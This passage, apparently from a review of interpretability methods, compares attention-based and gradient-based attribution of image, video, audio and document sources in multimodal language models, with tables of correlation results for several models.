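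These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over five types of task. The first column of numbers is the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, and the second is the fall in log-probability after hiding the five highest-scoring regions:

| Method | Rank correlation | Fall after hiding five regions |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Attention, all heads equal | 0.40 | 0.29 |
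| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Attention with learned head weights | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Plain attention was only slightly better than random scores, but attention with learned weights matched the best gradient-based method and took about a hundredth of the time. Random scores reached a surprisingly high correlation of 0.31. If the measure compares sets of hidden regions, this could be because any positive scores will correctly predict that hiding more regions has a larger effect.

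The learned weights depend on the task. Weights trained on mathematics reached 0.72 on other mathematics problems but only 0.54 on documents, where weights trained on documents reached 0.70. Training on a mixture of all the tasks restored the performance. Kang and colleagues hid image regions the same way in training and testing, so the results may be worse with another kind of removal. They studied only image regions, so they did not test whether the weights would give the right split between image and text.

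Yan and colleagues trained head weights for sources of every modality. Their results show that the need for training varies from model to model. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured effects for new questions:

| Model | Head weights | Video | Audio | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Equal, last third of layers | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Learned | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
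| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Equal, last third of layers | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Learned | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

Training added little for Qwen2.5-Omni, the model Yan and colleagues had used to choose their layers. In MiniCPM-o, most of the useful attention was in other layers, and the quotes that plain attention picked had less than a quarter of the effect of those that leave-one-out picked. The accurate 47% for images in Qwen2.5-Omni is therefore no reason to trust the same formula in another model.

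Training also removed most of the bias towards long quotes in Qwen2.5-Omni, reducing the correlation with length from 0.51 to 0.08 without any division by token count. About half of the learned weights were negative, so more attention from those heads predicted a smaller effect. Adding up all heads with equal positive weights treats that attention as a sign of a larger effect.

Gradient-times-attention also gives the heads different weights, but it computes them from the gradient for each input instead of learning fixed weights from removals. Neither study compared the two approaches.

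Kang and colleagues also found that the match between predicted and measured effects stayed stable when the model's reasoning led to a correct answer, but began to fall about a fifth of the way through the text when it led to a wrong one. This may be because they had trained the weights only on examples with correct answers.
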